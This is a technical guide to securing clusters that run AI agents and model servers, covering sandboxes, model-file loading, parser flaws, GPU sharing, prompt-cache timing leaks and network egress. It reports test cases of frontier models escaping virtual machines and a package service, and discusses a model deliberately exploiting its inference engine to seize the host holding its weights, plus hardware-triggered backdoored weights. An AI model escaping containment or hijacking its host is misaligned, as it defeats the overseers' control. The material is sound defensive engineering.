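Programs use the *container engine's socket* to start containers through Docker or a similar engine. The engine has full control of the host, so any program with access to the socket does too. Developers tend to expose the socket because an agent needs to build container images. Running a separate engine inside the worker's own gVisor sandbox or microVM lets the agent build images without that risk.

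*Unneeded devices* add code that reads data from the guest and may contain errors the guest can exploit. *MID-021*, a guideline from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, recommends minimising what a virtual machine can reach in its hypervisor. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a memory error in an optional way of connecting virtual devices in Firecracker. A guest administrator could crash Firecracker and, under further conditions, perhaps run code on the host. The option is off by default, and installations with that setting were not vulnerable. Turning it off can slow the disk and network, which is presumably why some operators had turned it on.

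*Reusing a sandbox* for a second user may expose the first user's files, running programs or memory. DeepSeek's platform reuses containers for short tasks, cleaning up after each one only on a "best-effort" basis, and uses new sandboxes for longer work. Amazon's Lambda service reuses a microVM many times, but only for the same customer's function and for at most 12 hours. Some fast-start systems keep live memory between requests, which *Readie* (2026) warns can weaken the isolation between them. It instead copies each new container from a saved snapshot. A snapshot is safe to share only if it was saved before any user's data or credentials were present. For similar reasons, Huang and colleagues delete leftover data before they turn an agent's working environment into a reusable image.

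Kubernetes Agent Sandbox lets operators put safe settings in a template. Its guide for Anthropic Managed Agents uses one template for every session's sandbox, which runs programs without administrator rights, makes the system files read-only and withholds the Kubernetes credential. The guide also recommends gVisor. Somebody could still write a laxer template, so Google's managed version adds a policy that rejects sandboxes not set up to run on gVisor machines. Operators who install the open-source version have to supply such a policy themselves.

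### Are virtual machines enough?

For years, virtual machines were the standard way to run untrusted code. Agache and colleagues were confident enough in Firecracker, with its hardening against side channels, to run different customers' code on the same hardware, as Amazon has done since 2018.

In August 2026, a frontier model escaped from an ordinary virtual machine in a test by Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), Dinaburg concludes that a virtual machine alone no longer contains a sufficiently advanced agent. The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed, writing "It won't work" when he introduced the test in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

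It is debatable how far this result applies to a production cluster. Dinaburg used QEMU on his own workstation, which ran an older Debian release with some protections against processor flaws turned off. A well-run cluster would be harder to attack. But the model succeeded again after he installed newer software and removed unneeded features, so poor maintenance can't fully explain its success.

Firecracker did better. The model froze the host but failed to escape from Firecracker. In the example cluster, a frozen host would interrupt 20 sessions, but no data would be stolen. Edera argues from this result that a small monitor isn't enough while every guest depends on KVM in the host's kernel, and proposes its own hypervisor, which uses no emulated devices by default. Trail of Bits has audited that hypervisor and, according to Edera, found no high-priority problems, but an audit is weaker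 evidence than surviving the same test would be. Rashidi's review found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark, so there is little independent evidence about which one isolates code best.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. Most code that reaches a code worker is careless or mildly hostile, and a maintained microVM stops it. It is less clear that a microVM would stop an attacker who can find new flaws and has hours to do it. Dinaburg let the model work for about 12 hours at a stretch, whereas half of DeepSeek's microVMs last less than 16 minutes. Short lifetimes help, but an attacker who develops a working method elsewhere may need only seconds to use it. It makes sense to keep using microVMs and to plan for one failing.

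### Planning for an escape

The first concern is *patch delay*, the time between a developer publishing a fix and the fix reaching running hosts. Dinaburg had installed every update his Debian release offered, yet his system still lacked fixes that the original developers had published. Some were missing because nobody had labelled the bugs as security problems, so a vulnerability scanner that relies on such labels would probably have missed them too. An operator should therefore follow the original projects directly for the few components that form the sandbox boundary, namely the host kernel with KVM, the monitor, and the libraries the monitor uses for disks and networking.

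Getting the fix onto the hosts also takes time. At Amazon, Agache and colleagues replaced each host's entire system image instead of updating packages one by one, because updating in place tended to leave hosts running different software. They also checked that the patch had reached every host. Suppose the example cluster waits up to three hours for a host's sessions to finish and takes another hour to rebuild the host. Replacing the ten hosts one at a time would take up to 40 hours and keep 180 workers available, while replacing two at a time would take up to 20 hours and keep 160 available. For an urgent flaw, the controller may have to end sessions early, which is easier if it can restart them from saved work.

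iximiuz Labs' online course *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer* is on hold because the company turned off nested virtualisation after serious flaws in KVM and the Linux kernel that had no fix yet. MicroVMs on rented virtual machines usually depend on nested virtualisation, which is running one virtual machine inside another. An organisation that runs microVMs directly on its own hardware can leave it off.

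Hosts should be disposable too, because destroying a worker after each session doesn't remove an attacker who has already reached the host. Rebuilding hosts from a known image on a schedule, such as once a day, limits how long an unnoticed intruder can stay. The host must not be able to change that image, or an intruder could alter it and survive the rebuild.

The remaining protection is to keep anything valuable off the CPU host, including the controller, the model's weights, long-lived credentials and other users' sessions. Huang and colleagues separate users to limit the damage from kernel faults and accept that each machine then holds fewer sandboxes.

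### A decision rule

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. For a code worker, the likelihood depends on who wrote the code and how capable the attacker is. The damage depends on what shares the host. A builder can start at the top of this table and move down until every part of a row fits. If it's unclear whether a row fits, the lower row is safer.

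| Who wrote the code | Most capable attacker expected | What else is on the host | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, or a model working for that user | None, only mistakes | That user's own work | Landlock and seccomp, or a container |
| A model or members of one team, using outside packages | Someone using known flaws | Sessions from the same team | gVisor or a microVM for each session |
| People whose data must stay separate | Someone able to find new flaws | Sessions from one group only | A microVM for each session, on hosts reserved for that group |
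| Anyone, including known attackers | A model with strong hacking skills and hours to work | Nothing of value | A microVM on its own physical machine, rebuilt after each job |

Anthropic's deployment guide supports the first row. It describes Anthropic's lightweight process sandbox as a significant improvement for many individual developers and automated build systems. WebAssembly can replace the container in that row if the code compiles to it.

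The organisation should review the attacker column whenever it changes models, because a new model may be much better at finding flaws than the one the builder chose the sandbox for, even if the users and their projects stay the same.

If several teams with separate data use the example cluster, it belongs in the third row. Four teams could have three, three, two and two of the ten hosts. An escape would then expose at most 20 sessions, all from one team. This arrangement is less flexible, since a team with two hosts can run only 40 workers at once, even when another team's hosts are idle.

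## Isolating model servers and the GPUs they use

The controller destroys a code worker after one session, but a model server may run for weeks. It processes the prompts of everyone assigned to it, holds a copy of the weights, and controls GPUs through a large driver. A sandbox doesn't protect the prompts and weights inside the server, so the builder has to limit what enters and leaves it at each stage of its lifecycle, beginning with the model file.

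### Loading the weights

Python's *pickle* format stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Some objects need special set-up, so a pickle file can name a function to call and the arguments to pass to it. The file's author can choose a function that runs a shell command, and when the server loads the file, that command runs with all the server's permissions. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which malicious pickle models stole credentials and gave attackers remote control of machines.

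*Safetensors* is a format that Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, developed to avoid this. Each file starts with a table of the arrays' names, number types, shapes and positions, and the rest is raw numbers. The loader copies the numbers and has nothing to execute, although a false length in the table could still make a careless loader read or write the wrong memory. There is some reassuring evidence from a similar format, GGUF, which the serving program llama.cpp uses. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) ran more than 12 million automated tests on llama.cpp's GGUF parser in 24 hours. They found no crashes, and no malformed file loaded successfully.

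Safetensors doesn't protect against *custom model code*. A table of numbers can't define a new kind of layer, so developers of unusual models publish Python files alongside the weights. Hugging Face's loading library runs these files if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. The code has the same permissions as any other program the user starts.

Siddiq and colleagues counted how many repositories on five model-sharing platforms include such code.

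| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

OpenMMLab's figure is a result of the method, because the study included every repository on that platform. The low share on Hugging Face may understate how often an organisation encounters the problem, because many repositories are variants of a few standard designs, while new and popular models, such as DeepSeek-R1, may need their own code.

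The researchers then identified 67,009 Python files that could run during loading and scanned them for weaknesses. The scanner Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code and 31.9% of those on OpenCSG, but most of its warnings concerned a minor programming habit. Semgrep, another scanner, flagged fewer Hugging Face repositories (4.6%), but its warnings were more serious. On every platform, around half or more of them concerned unsafe loading of data, often through pickle. These warnings identify risky patterns, and most are probably not attacks. The researchers also tried several tools that Hugging Face uses to check uploads, which found nothing in the code that runs during loading because they mainly inspect the saved model files. A clean scan on a model's web page is therefore weak evidence that its Python code is safe.

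Turning `trust_remote_code` off should prevent custom code from running, but the switch has failed at least twice in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes a flaw in how vLLM loaded configuration files, which let one repository redirect the loader to a second and run the second one's code regardless of the setting. OSV's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) reports that the code for two model families always turned the option on, even when the user had explicitly turned it off. Version 0.18.0 fixed that second flaw. The switch is inside the worker, so the builder also needs a safeguard outside it. The simplest is to store no Python files with the weights and block the server from downloading any. If a model can't run without custom code, someone should review one version and build it into the server's image, where it counts as part of the server.

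The tokenizer files and the cache of compiled code need the same care as the weights. The *tokenizer* converts text into *tokens*, the numbered pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and converts the model's output back into text. NVIDIA's security researchers warn that someone who tampers with the tokenizer's files can change what the model receives from what the user typed. vLLM caches compiled code to speed up later starts. According to *Security*, vLLM's guide for operators, the server loads this cache without checking its integrity, and some of the cached formats can run code. If other machines can write to the cache, an attacker on one of them could easily run code on the server, even if the operator checks the fingerprint of every weight file.

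A fingerprint can show that a model file is unchanged, but not that its author was honest. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model stayed harmless on an NVIDIA GPU, but on an Apple computer the same weights produced a request to run a shell command, because the two chips round numbers slightly differently. CertiK advises auditing a model on the hardware that will run it. An audit can still miss a trigger, so the controller also has to check each command the model proposes. Fingerprints don't cover the hardware either, and Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reports on hardware attacks that changed chatbots' answers.

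### Accepting requests

In the example cluster, only the controller needs to send requests to a model server. vLLM can require a key, but its guide warns that the key protects only some of the server's endpoints. Anyone who can reach the port without a key may still be able to run the model, pause it, abort other people's requests or replace the weights. The guide recommends a proxy that forwards requests only to a short list of endpoints.

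Several optional features give a client more power than it needs. One loads small add-ons to the model, called *LoRA adapters*, while the server is running. Another adds a separate port with no authentication. Plugins can replace the server's standard functions without warning. A demonstration tool runs model-written Python in a Docker container, which by default inherits the host's network settings. Turning this tool on would put a code worker next to the weights, possibly with a route to the server's internal ports. These features are off by default, and the example cluster needs none of them.

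A request from the controller can still contain hostile data from a user. If the model accepts images, a request may include a URL for the server to fetch, and a user could choose an internal address that only the server can reach. vLLM can restrict downloads to a list of approved sites, and operators should also stop it from following redirects to other sites. In this cluster, it's simpler for the controller to fetch the image and send the data, so the model server needs no outbound connection.

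Small requests can also use up enormous resources. A client can send a few hundred bytes of compressed data that expand to hundreds of gigabytes, so vLLM now checks the expanded size before it allocates memory. It also limits how many alternative answers a client can ask for in one request. The default limit is 16,384, and the guide suggests 64 or 128 for public services. An agent normally needs one answer at a time, so the controller can set the number of answers per request to one.

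Ordinary text can also cause failures. Models use special tokens to mark, for example, where a user's message begins. *Token Injection* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that text containing such markers could crash a serving program that processed them as real ones. The fix is to convert user text to tokens in a mode that treats every marker as ordinary characters, and to insert the real markers separately.

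### Traffic between nodes

When a model is too large for one machine, several machines, or *nodes*, each run part of it and exchange intermediate results for every token. vLLM's guide calls all this traffic "insecure by default". The nodes communicate through PyTorch, a machine-learning library whose communication system sends unencrypted messages and accepts connections from anywhere without checking who is connecting. PyTorch's developers left out authorisation for speed, assuming that the network is private.

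A service configured with a private network address may still accept connections from other networks. vLLM once had a service for moving cached data between nodes, and operators could give it a private address. But PyTorch used that address only for outgoing connections and listened on every network the machine belonged to. The service also read incoming messages with pickle, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) explains that PyTorch's developers considered the listening behaviour intentional, so vLLM added its own workaround in version 0.8.5. The vulnerability affected only an older vLLM engine with this service. Operators could have found the problem by trying to connect from a neighbouring machine, but not by reading the configuration.

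The same unsafe use of pickle appeared in several competing products. In November 2025, Oligo Security published its findings on the flaw, which it calls ShadowMQ and first found in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. Llama Stack received messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, using a function that unpickles whatever arrives, and the connection had no authentication. Oligo then found nearly identical code in other model servers and traced it to copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang, for instance, began with a note that it was "Adapted from vLLM".

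| Software | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format for plain data |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact format for plain data |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Had not fixed it |

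Some of these repairs are stronger than others. Plain data formats remove the ability to run code. A secret key keeps strangers out, but if the software still unpickles messages, an attacker who takes over one node can use its key to take over the others. vLLM's change protected users of the new engine. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* advised anyone still on the old one to use a secure network. Many operators had not followed that kind of advice. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections exposed to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to production model servers.

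Nodes that run one model together should therefore count as a single worker in the permission table. vLLM's developers make the same assumption about clusters managed with Ray, a tool for distributing work across machines. By default, vLLM copies most of the main process's environment variables to the other nodes, including any access keys they contain. Encrypting the connections protects them from outsiders but doesn't protect the nodes from each other.

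The example cluster can avoid most of this risk by having the firewall block all traffic between its two servers, since each holds a complete copy of the model. vLLM may still open PyTorch's ports for communication among the eight GPUs in one server, so the firewall must also block all other traffic to those ports.

### Parsing the model's output

The model's output is a series of token numbers. A program called a *parser* turns them into text and separates the answer from any reasoning and tool requests. The model generates every token, and a web page or file in the prompt may have influenced the result. The parser's input is therefore untrusted, even though it comes from the organisation's own GPUs.

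vLLM had a flaw in its parser for the coding model Qwen3-Coder. The parser converted the arguments of each tool request from text into values such as numbers or lists. If it didn't recognise an argument's type, it passed the text to Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), any authenticated user who could get the model to put code in an argument could run it on the server. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* dates the flaw to July 2025 and the patch to 20 August. The right approach is to use a decoder that accepts only plain data and rejects anything else.

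Kane (2026), in *LLMs could control their host machines by exploiting inference engines*, reports that vLLM's lead maintainer merged the code so that people could start using the model, even though an automated reviewer had called it a critical security problem. Kane expects more such mistakes because vLLM supports over 200 model designs, many with their own output formats, and its developers are under pressure to make it fast. In a more recent, harmless example, a model repeated a marker that a user had typed, and vLLM treated the rest of the answer as private reasoning.

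Kane's main concern is that a model might deliberately exploit a parser to take over the machine that holds its weights. He is unsure how likely this is, and thinks finding a usable flaw would be harder than producing the tokens to exploit it. But the defence matters whatever the model's motives, since a malicious user could exploit the same flaw through an obedient model.

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined 295 security advisories that mentioned language-model software and found no new kinds of coding error. Running data as code was the most common error, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of data, with 22 each. So the usual remedies apply: simple data formats, strict decoders, and a parser with few permissions.

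### Moving the parser off the GPU host

Under one proposal, the GPU host would return only the model's score for each possible next token. A second host would choose the token, a step called *sampling*, and parse the result. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the parser would then control a machine with no model weights on it.

Sending the scores takes a lot of bandwidth. If the model has 150,000 possible tokens and each score takes 2 bytes, the scores for one output token take up 300 KB. A server handling 100 sessions at 50 tokens a second each must then send 1.5 GB a second. A fast data-centre network can carry that, but the GPU host must also wait for each chosen token before it can compute the next one. A network delay of half a millisecond would add 2.5% to the 20 milliseconds that each token takes. Sending only the 50 highest scores would reduce the traffic to a tiny fraction of that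 amount, but it would rule out some sampling methods.

The alternative is to sample on the GPU host and return only the chosen token's number. At 4 bytes a token, the same load comes to 20 KB a second. vLLM already supports this. A server without a GPU converts the request into token numbers, as vLLM's *Renderer APIs* describes, and the GPU server accepts and returns only numbers. The server without a GPU then parses the output using the functions in vLLM's *Derenderer APIs*. This moves image processing, text conversion and parsing off the GPU host. PyTorch's blog describes a separate project, Shepherd Model Gateway, that moved the same work for speed, because expensive GPUs sat idle while it was being done.

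For most clusters, returning token numbers is a better choice than returning scores, which offers only a little more protection. Sampling is mostly arithmetic, with far less room for error than parsing. The main exception is a feature that forces the output to fit a grammar supplied with the request. The code that reads the grammar works alongside the sampler, so moving the sampler off the GPU host would move that code too. An operator who returns token numbers can instead turn the feature off or allow only approved grammars. An attacker who controls the GPU host can choose the output under either arrangement, because they can give any token an overwhelming score.

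vLLM's version has a drawback for applications that show text as the model produces it. The parsing server keeps no memory between calls, so the client has to resend the whole prompt with every new piece of output. With a prompt of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000 tokens, sent one at a time, the client would send 100 million token numbers. At six characters each, that is 600 MB for one answer. The controller in the example cluster doesn't have this problem. It must see a complete command before deciding whether to allow it, so it can wait and parse the whole answer in one call.

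The two servers also need matching settings. If the settings differ, vLLM gives no error and may divide the output differently into reasoning, answer and tool requests. The controller should therefore check the command that the parser produces, and should never treat text as harmless because the parser labelled it as reasoning. The parsing server still handles hostile input, so it needs its own sandbox and access only to the controller and the model server.

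### Dividing a GPU between workers

GPUs are expensive, so operators often want several workers to share one. The three common arrangements differ in what the workers still share.

| Arrangement | What each worker gets | What the workers still share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-device assignment | Complete GPUs, attached to its own virtual machine | The hypervisor, and the GPU's firmware when another worker uses it later |
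| Hardware partitioning (MIG) | A fixed part of one GPU's processors, cache and memory | The GPU's firmware, its connection to the host and, for containers, the host's driver |
| Time-slicing | Turns on the whole GPU | Almost everything, including the memory supply |

With *whole-device assignment*, the hypervisor gives a virtual machine direct control of a GPU. Because a GPU can read and write the host's main memory on its own, the host uses a hardware component called an IOMMU to restrict the GPU to that virtual machine's memory. The worker runs at nearly full speed, but the operator can't lend the GPU's idle capacity to anyone else without taking the GPU away from the virtual machine.

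NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU* (MIG) feature can split a data-centre GPU into as many as seven parts. Each part has its own memory and path to that memory, so a busy worker has little effect on its neighbours. MIG suits small models, but not the example cluster's main model, which puts 75 GB of weights on each GPU, too much for half of a 141 GB GPU.

*Time-slicing* lets programs take turns using a GPU. The driver gives each program its own memory addresses, so one can't normally read another's data. But time-slicing doesn't reserve memory for each program, and a serious error in one can stop the others. This makes it reasonable for one team's experiments but a poor choice for untrusted workers that must be isolated from each other.

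The driver matters as much to isolation as the division of the hardware. When a model server runs in an ordinary container, it sends commands to the GPU driver in the host's kernel. The driver is large and complex, and a flaw in it could give the server control of the host. This remains true with MIG, because containers on different parts of the GPU still use the same driver. gVisor reduces the risk by passing on only the driver commands it recognises, though those still reach the host's driver. In a virtual machine with its own GPU, the driver runs in the guest kernel, so an attacker who exploits it gains control of only that virtual machine.

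The *container toolkit* makes a GPU available inside a container. It runs with administrator rights on the host while the container starts, and it handles files from the container's image. NVIDIA patched flaws in its toolkit in 2024 and 2025 that could let a malicious image take over the host. Operators should update the toolkit as promptly as they update the kernel, and start only images they have built themselves. Running the toolkit inside the virtual machine also keeps such flaws from affecting the host.

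Whole-device assignment requires a virtual machine monitor that supports it, such as QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor. Removing unneeded emulated devices is as important for model servers as for code workers. Protecting the server from its host requires confidential computing, which some GPUs support.

### What stays in memory

Data can remain in memory after a program has finished with it. In 2024, researchers at Trail of Bits showed that on some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, one program could read data that another had left in fast scratch memory and use it to reconstruct a model's answers. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected, but the operator should still reset a GPU and overwrite its memory before giving it to a different group of users. At 4.8 TB a second, writing to all 141 GB takes about 30 milliseconds, so overwriting the memory adds little delay.

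Prompts also pass through the host's main memory, so clearing the GPU doesn't remove every copy. Ibrahim and colleagues put random markers in prompts and searched the memory of local model-serving programs after the model had answered. They recovered the prompts because the software had made several copies while processing the request and never erased them. Overwriting the known copies removed much of the data but not all of it. Some desktop applications also saved prompts to disk as plain text. Destroying the virtual machine is more thorough than erasing each copy, provided the host hasn't written the guest's memory to a swap file or crash dump.

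The server also keeps some data in memory on purpose. As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate values that are needed for later tokens, and the server stores them in the *KV cache*. If another prompt begins with the same text, the server can reuse those values and start answering sooner. An attacker using the same server can therefore guess the beginning of someone else's prompt, submit the guess and measure the delay, because a fast response suggests that the guess was right.

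Response times distinguish cached from uncached text very reliably. vLLM's guide cites research that achieved an AUC of 0.99 when the matching text was only eight tokens long. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cached prompt looks faster than a randomly chosen uncached one, so 0.5 is chance. Ibrahim and colleagues got an AUC of 1.0 for all four models they tested, even over an internet connection with an average round trip of 78 milliseconds. The attacker still has to guess the text, which is easy when only one word of a standard form is unknown but infeasible for a long, original document.

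vLLM's defence is a *cache salt*, a secret value that the controller attaches to each request. Only requests with the same salt can share cached text. One salt per user prevents leaks between users, and one per team lets colleagues benefit from each other's cache. The cost is repeated work. With four teams, the server computes the agent's standard instructions four times instead of once. The salt has to be long and random, since someone who obtains it can carry out the attack again.

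A salt doesn't protect against mistakes in who may use saved data. Ibrahim and colleagues found that llama.cpp let one authenticated client restore another client's conversation in all 200 attempts. A similar problem can occur with images in vLLM. A client can label an image with an identifier to avoid processing it again, but if two clients use the same identifier for different images, the second gets results based on the first one's image. The controller should assign these identifiers itself, at random. vLLM's developers say that no such option separates users who share a server, and they recommend a dedicated server for each group that needs isolation.

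### Errors that mix up users' data

Ordinary, valid requests alone can break the separation between users. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a tool that looks for such errors in vLLM and SGLang. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see what breaks. Most fuzzers vary one input at a time, but GRIEF varies the timing of many overlapping requests and which ones a client cancels. When an answer looks wrong, GRIEF repeats the test under controlled conditions. It reports an error only if the original answer would have been clearly unlikely, which excludes cases where two words were almost equally probable.

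The researchers ran the tool on each program for eight hours, using a very small model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed 10. Their breakdown by type lists only 13.

| Type of error | Found | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or mixed-up data | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown for other users | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or permanent stall | 2 | 1 |

In one case, the server reused old cache data from a different request and, with no error message, gave a user a wrong value from someone else's prompt. In another, a single unusual but valid request made other users wait 1,361 times as long for the first token, then stopped their answers completely. A third error crashed SGLang when it received a certain mix of requests with and without LoRA adapters. The crash came some time after those requests, which would have made the logs misleading to anyone investigating.

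The study's use of a small model probably doesn't matter much, because these errors are in the scheduling and caching code. The study can't show how often they occur in normal use. But eight hours of testing found mixed-up data in both programs, which is a strong reason not to rely on one server process to separate users. The results also support turning off unneeded features, because each one adds combinations that developers may not have tested.

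In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make a shared server safe even if the serving program is faulty or an attacker has taken it over. They first demonstrated the danger by using an old vLLM flaw to change how the server looked up cached data. When two users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves to the model, it greeted both as Alice. The GPU ran only its normal programs, but the compromised server had pointed them at the wrong data.

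The GIFT system moves control of the GPUs from the serving program to a small trusted *monitor* in a separate virtual machine. Each user's tokens arrive encrypted with that user's key. The serving program decides which requests to run and where to put the data, but doesn't need to read any of it. The monitor decrypts the data, sends it to the GPU and starts the computation. It encrypts each result with the key of the user it belongs to before handing it back.

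The monitor also has to track who owns each result. Checking every instruction on the GPU would be too slow, and the paper cites an earlier method that made GPU programs three times slower. A model server runs a fixed set of GPU programs whose data follows predictable paths, so GIFT uses rules that are written in advance from an analysis of each program. A rule can state, for example, which parts of the output depend on which parts of the input. While the GPU works, the monitor applies these rules on the CPU to large blocks of memory. It detects any computation that would combine two users' private data, and it refuses to run any GPU program it doesn't recognise.

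GIFT reduced a fully loaded server's token output by at most 5% and added almost no delay. A version that also protects users from the host's operating system reduced output by up to 7%, or 10.7% when the server used speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead.

That is a small burden compared with buying more servers. The monitor has 5,600 lines of code, while vLLM has 146,000 and PyTorch 2.4 million, though the monitor's virtual machine presumably has to include the GPU driver too. GIFT should stop the kind of data mix-up between users that GRIEF found. Shi and colleagues exclude slowdowns, crashes, wrong answers and timing leaks from the problems it addresses. Someone also has to analyse every new GPU program, and serving software changes quickly. vLLM's developers made about 7,500 changes in a year. GIFT is still a research system, and separate servers are simpler for an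 organisation that can afford them.

### A configuration for the example cluster

The four teams in the example cluster have data that must stay separate, but there are only two GPU servers. At its original precision, the model takes up all eight GPUs in a machine, so giving each team its own model server would need two more machines. If the model still works well enough at half its numerical precision, the weights shrink from 600 GB to 300 GB and fit on four GPUs, again with 75 GB on each. Each machine can then run two virtual machines with four whole GPUs apiece, which is enough for one model server per team.

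| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| One virtual machine with four whole GPUs for each team | An error or break-in at one model server exposes one team's prompts, and a driver flaw doesn't give access to the host |
| Only safetensors files, with approved fingerprints for every file the server loads | Loading the model can't run code from the file, and nobody can quietly change the tokenizer |
| No custom model code or shared compilation cache | Both can run code even when the weights are safe |
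| Text conversion and parsing in a separate microVM for each team, on a CPU machine that runs no code workers | A parser flaw exposes one team's requests but no weights |
| A proxy that lets the controller and that team's parser reach only the address for generating tokens | vLLM's key leaves other addresses unprotected, including one that can abort requests |
| No network traffic between model servers | Each has a complete model, so a compromised one has no reason to contact another |
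| No adapters, plugins, built-in tools or user-supplied grammars | The cluster doesn't need them, and they add code that handles untrusted data |
| A shared prompt cache within each team | Team members may see each other's data, so the faster responses create no new exposure |
| A new virtual machine every night, and a GPU reset before a different team uses it | This removes old prompts, along with any intruder inside the virtual machine |

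The teams have three, three, two and two code-worker hosts, with 60, 60, 40 and 40 sessions. Taking over one model server now exposes at most 60 sessions. It exposed about 194 when all the teams shared two servers and the controller chose one at random for each call. An attacker who escapes from the virtual machine to the GPU host can reach both teams on that machine. Pairing each large team with a small one limits the exposure to 100 sessions.

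A team with its own server can't use another team's idle GPUs and has no spare if its server crashes. Loading a 300 GB model at 5 GB a second takes a minute, so a crash would interrupt work briefly, but a hardware failure could stop a team until someone reassigns GPUs. If lower precision makes the model noticeably worse, the organisation has to choose between buying more machines and letting two teams share a server. Teams that share should at least have separate cache salts, and the organisation should pair teams whose data would do the least harm if it leaked between them.

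## Restricting network paths and credentials

A sandbox keeps hostile code away from the host, but the code may not need the host to do harm. With an open network connection, a program inside an intact microVM can upload everything it can read. Tuttle (2026) makes this point in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, written for Vercel, a cloud company that sells a sandbox service.

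Operators often say that their workers have "no internet access". That is true only if every path out of the cluster is blocked, and one firewall rule rarely blocks them all. Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents, had two gaps in its network blocking in June 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) reports that the product's list of allowed sites applied only to web traffic and not to DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. A worker could therefore look up any name, and could send data out by putting it in the name. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), the product blocked ICMP, the protocol behind the `ping` command, when it created a network but not when it rebuilt the network after a restart.

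### Drawing the paths as a graph

A builder can find paths to the internet by drawing the system as a directed graph. Each component, including the internet, is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that A can cause B to send a request. A has a path to the internet if following the arrows from A leads there.

An arrow is different from a network connection. A worker that downloads a file from a server has a connection to it, but there is no arrow if the server only replies. There can also be an arrow without a connection. A model server never contacts the controller, but its output can name a command that the controller then sends to a code worker.

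These are the arrows in the example cluster if its package mirror fetches missing packages on demand.

| Component | What it can cause to send a request | How |
|---|---|---|
| Code worker | Controller, package mirror | A result leads to another model call, and a missing package leads to a download |
| Model server or parser | Controller | The output can name a command |
| Controller | Code workers, parsers, approved outside services | It assigns work and carries out approved actions |
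| File store | Code workers | Workers run the project files it supplies |
| Package mirror | Code workers, internet | Workers run its packages, and it downloads new ones |

The builder finds every component with a path to the internet by working backwards from the internet. The mirror has an arrow to the internet, so it goes on the list first. The 200 code workers have arrows to the mirror, so they go on next. The controller and the file store follow because they have arrows to the code workers, then the model servers and parsers because they have arrows to the controller. After four rounds, every component is on the list. Even a model server that can't open any outside connection has a path through the controller, a code worker and the mirror.

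If the mirror holds a fixed set of packages and a firewall blocks all its outgoing connections, it can only reply to requests. The arrows from the code workers to the mirror and from the mirror to the internet therefore disappear. No arrow now points to the internet, so the backward search stops immediately. The approved outside services are still reachable, because a code worker's result can influence the model, whose next output may include a request for the controller to contact one of them. "No internet access" would therefore still be inaccurate, but the operator could say that every path out passes through the controller, which decides on each request.

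The cluster's DNS server should answer only from a fixed list of internal names. Every code worker would be able to query it, so if it forwarded unfamiliar names to outside servers, workers could communicate with the outside through it despite the other network restrictions.

The graph shows what components do when they work as designed, but a software flaw can add an arrow. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) warns that a worker that takes over an allowlisted service can reach whatever that service can reach. OpenAI's models escaped this way in July through a package service. The builder should therefore repeat the search with an arrow for every connection from a worker to a supporting service. In the example cluster, an attacker who takes over the prefilled mirror still can't reach the internet, because the firewall blocks the mirror's own traffic.

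### Deny by default, then allow named destinations

The safest starting point is to block all outgoing traffic and add only the connections that the cluster needs. Products have different defaults. Vercel gives sandboxes unrestricted internet access unless the customer sets a policy. Cloudflare (2026) describes an allowlist that blocks all other hosts once the customer sets it. Tuttle's examples of recent bypasses include an empty allowlist that let everything through, so that case is worth testing in any product.

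The example cluster needs very few connections.

| Component | Connections it may open |
|---|---|
| Code worker | Controller, package mirror |
| CPU host | File store, to fetch and save its sessions' projects |
| Model server | File store, to read the weights |
| Parser | Its own team's model server |
| Package mirror and file store | None |
| Controller | Parsers, model servers, file store, approved outside services |

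The internal machines have fixed addresses, so the firewall can list them. Outside services are harder to list by address because their addresses change and many services may share one. An *egress proxy*, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through, can check names instead. Vercel's firewall does this on the host. Most web connections use TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, and the client normally starts by sending the site's name unencrypted. The firewall reads that name, checks it against a list of names, and refuses the connection or passes it on without decrypting the rest.

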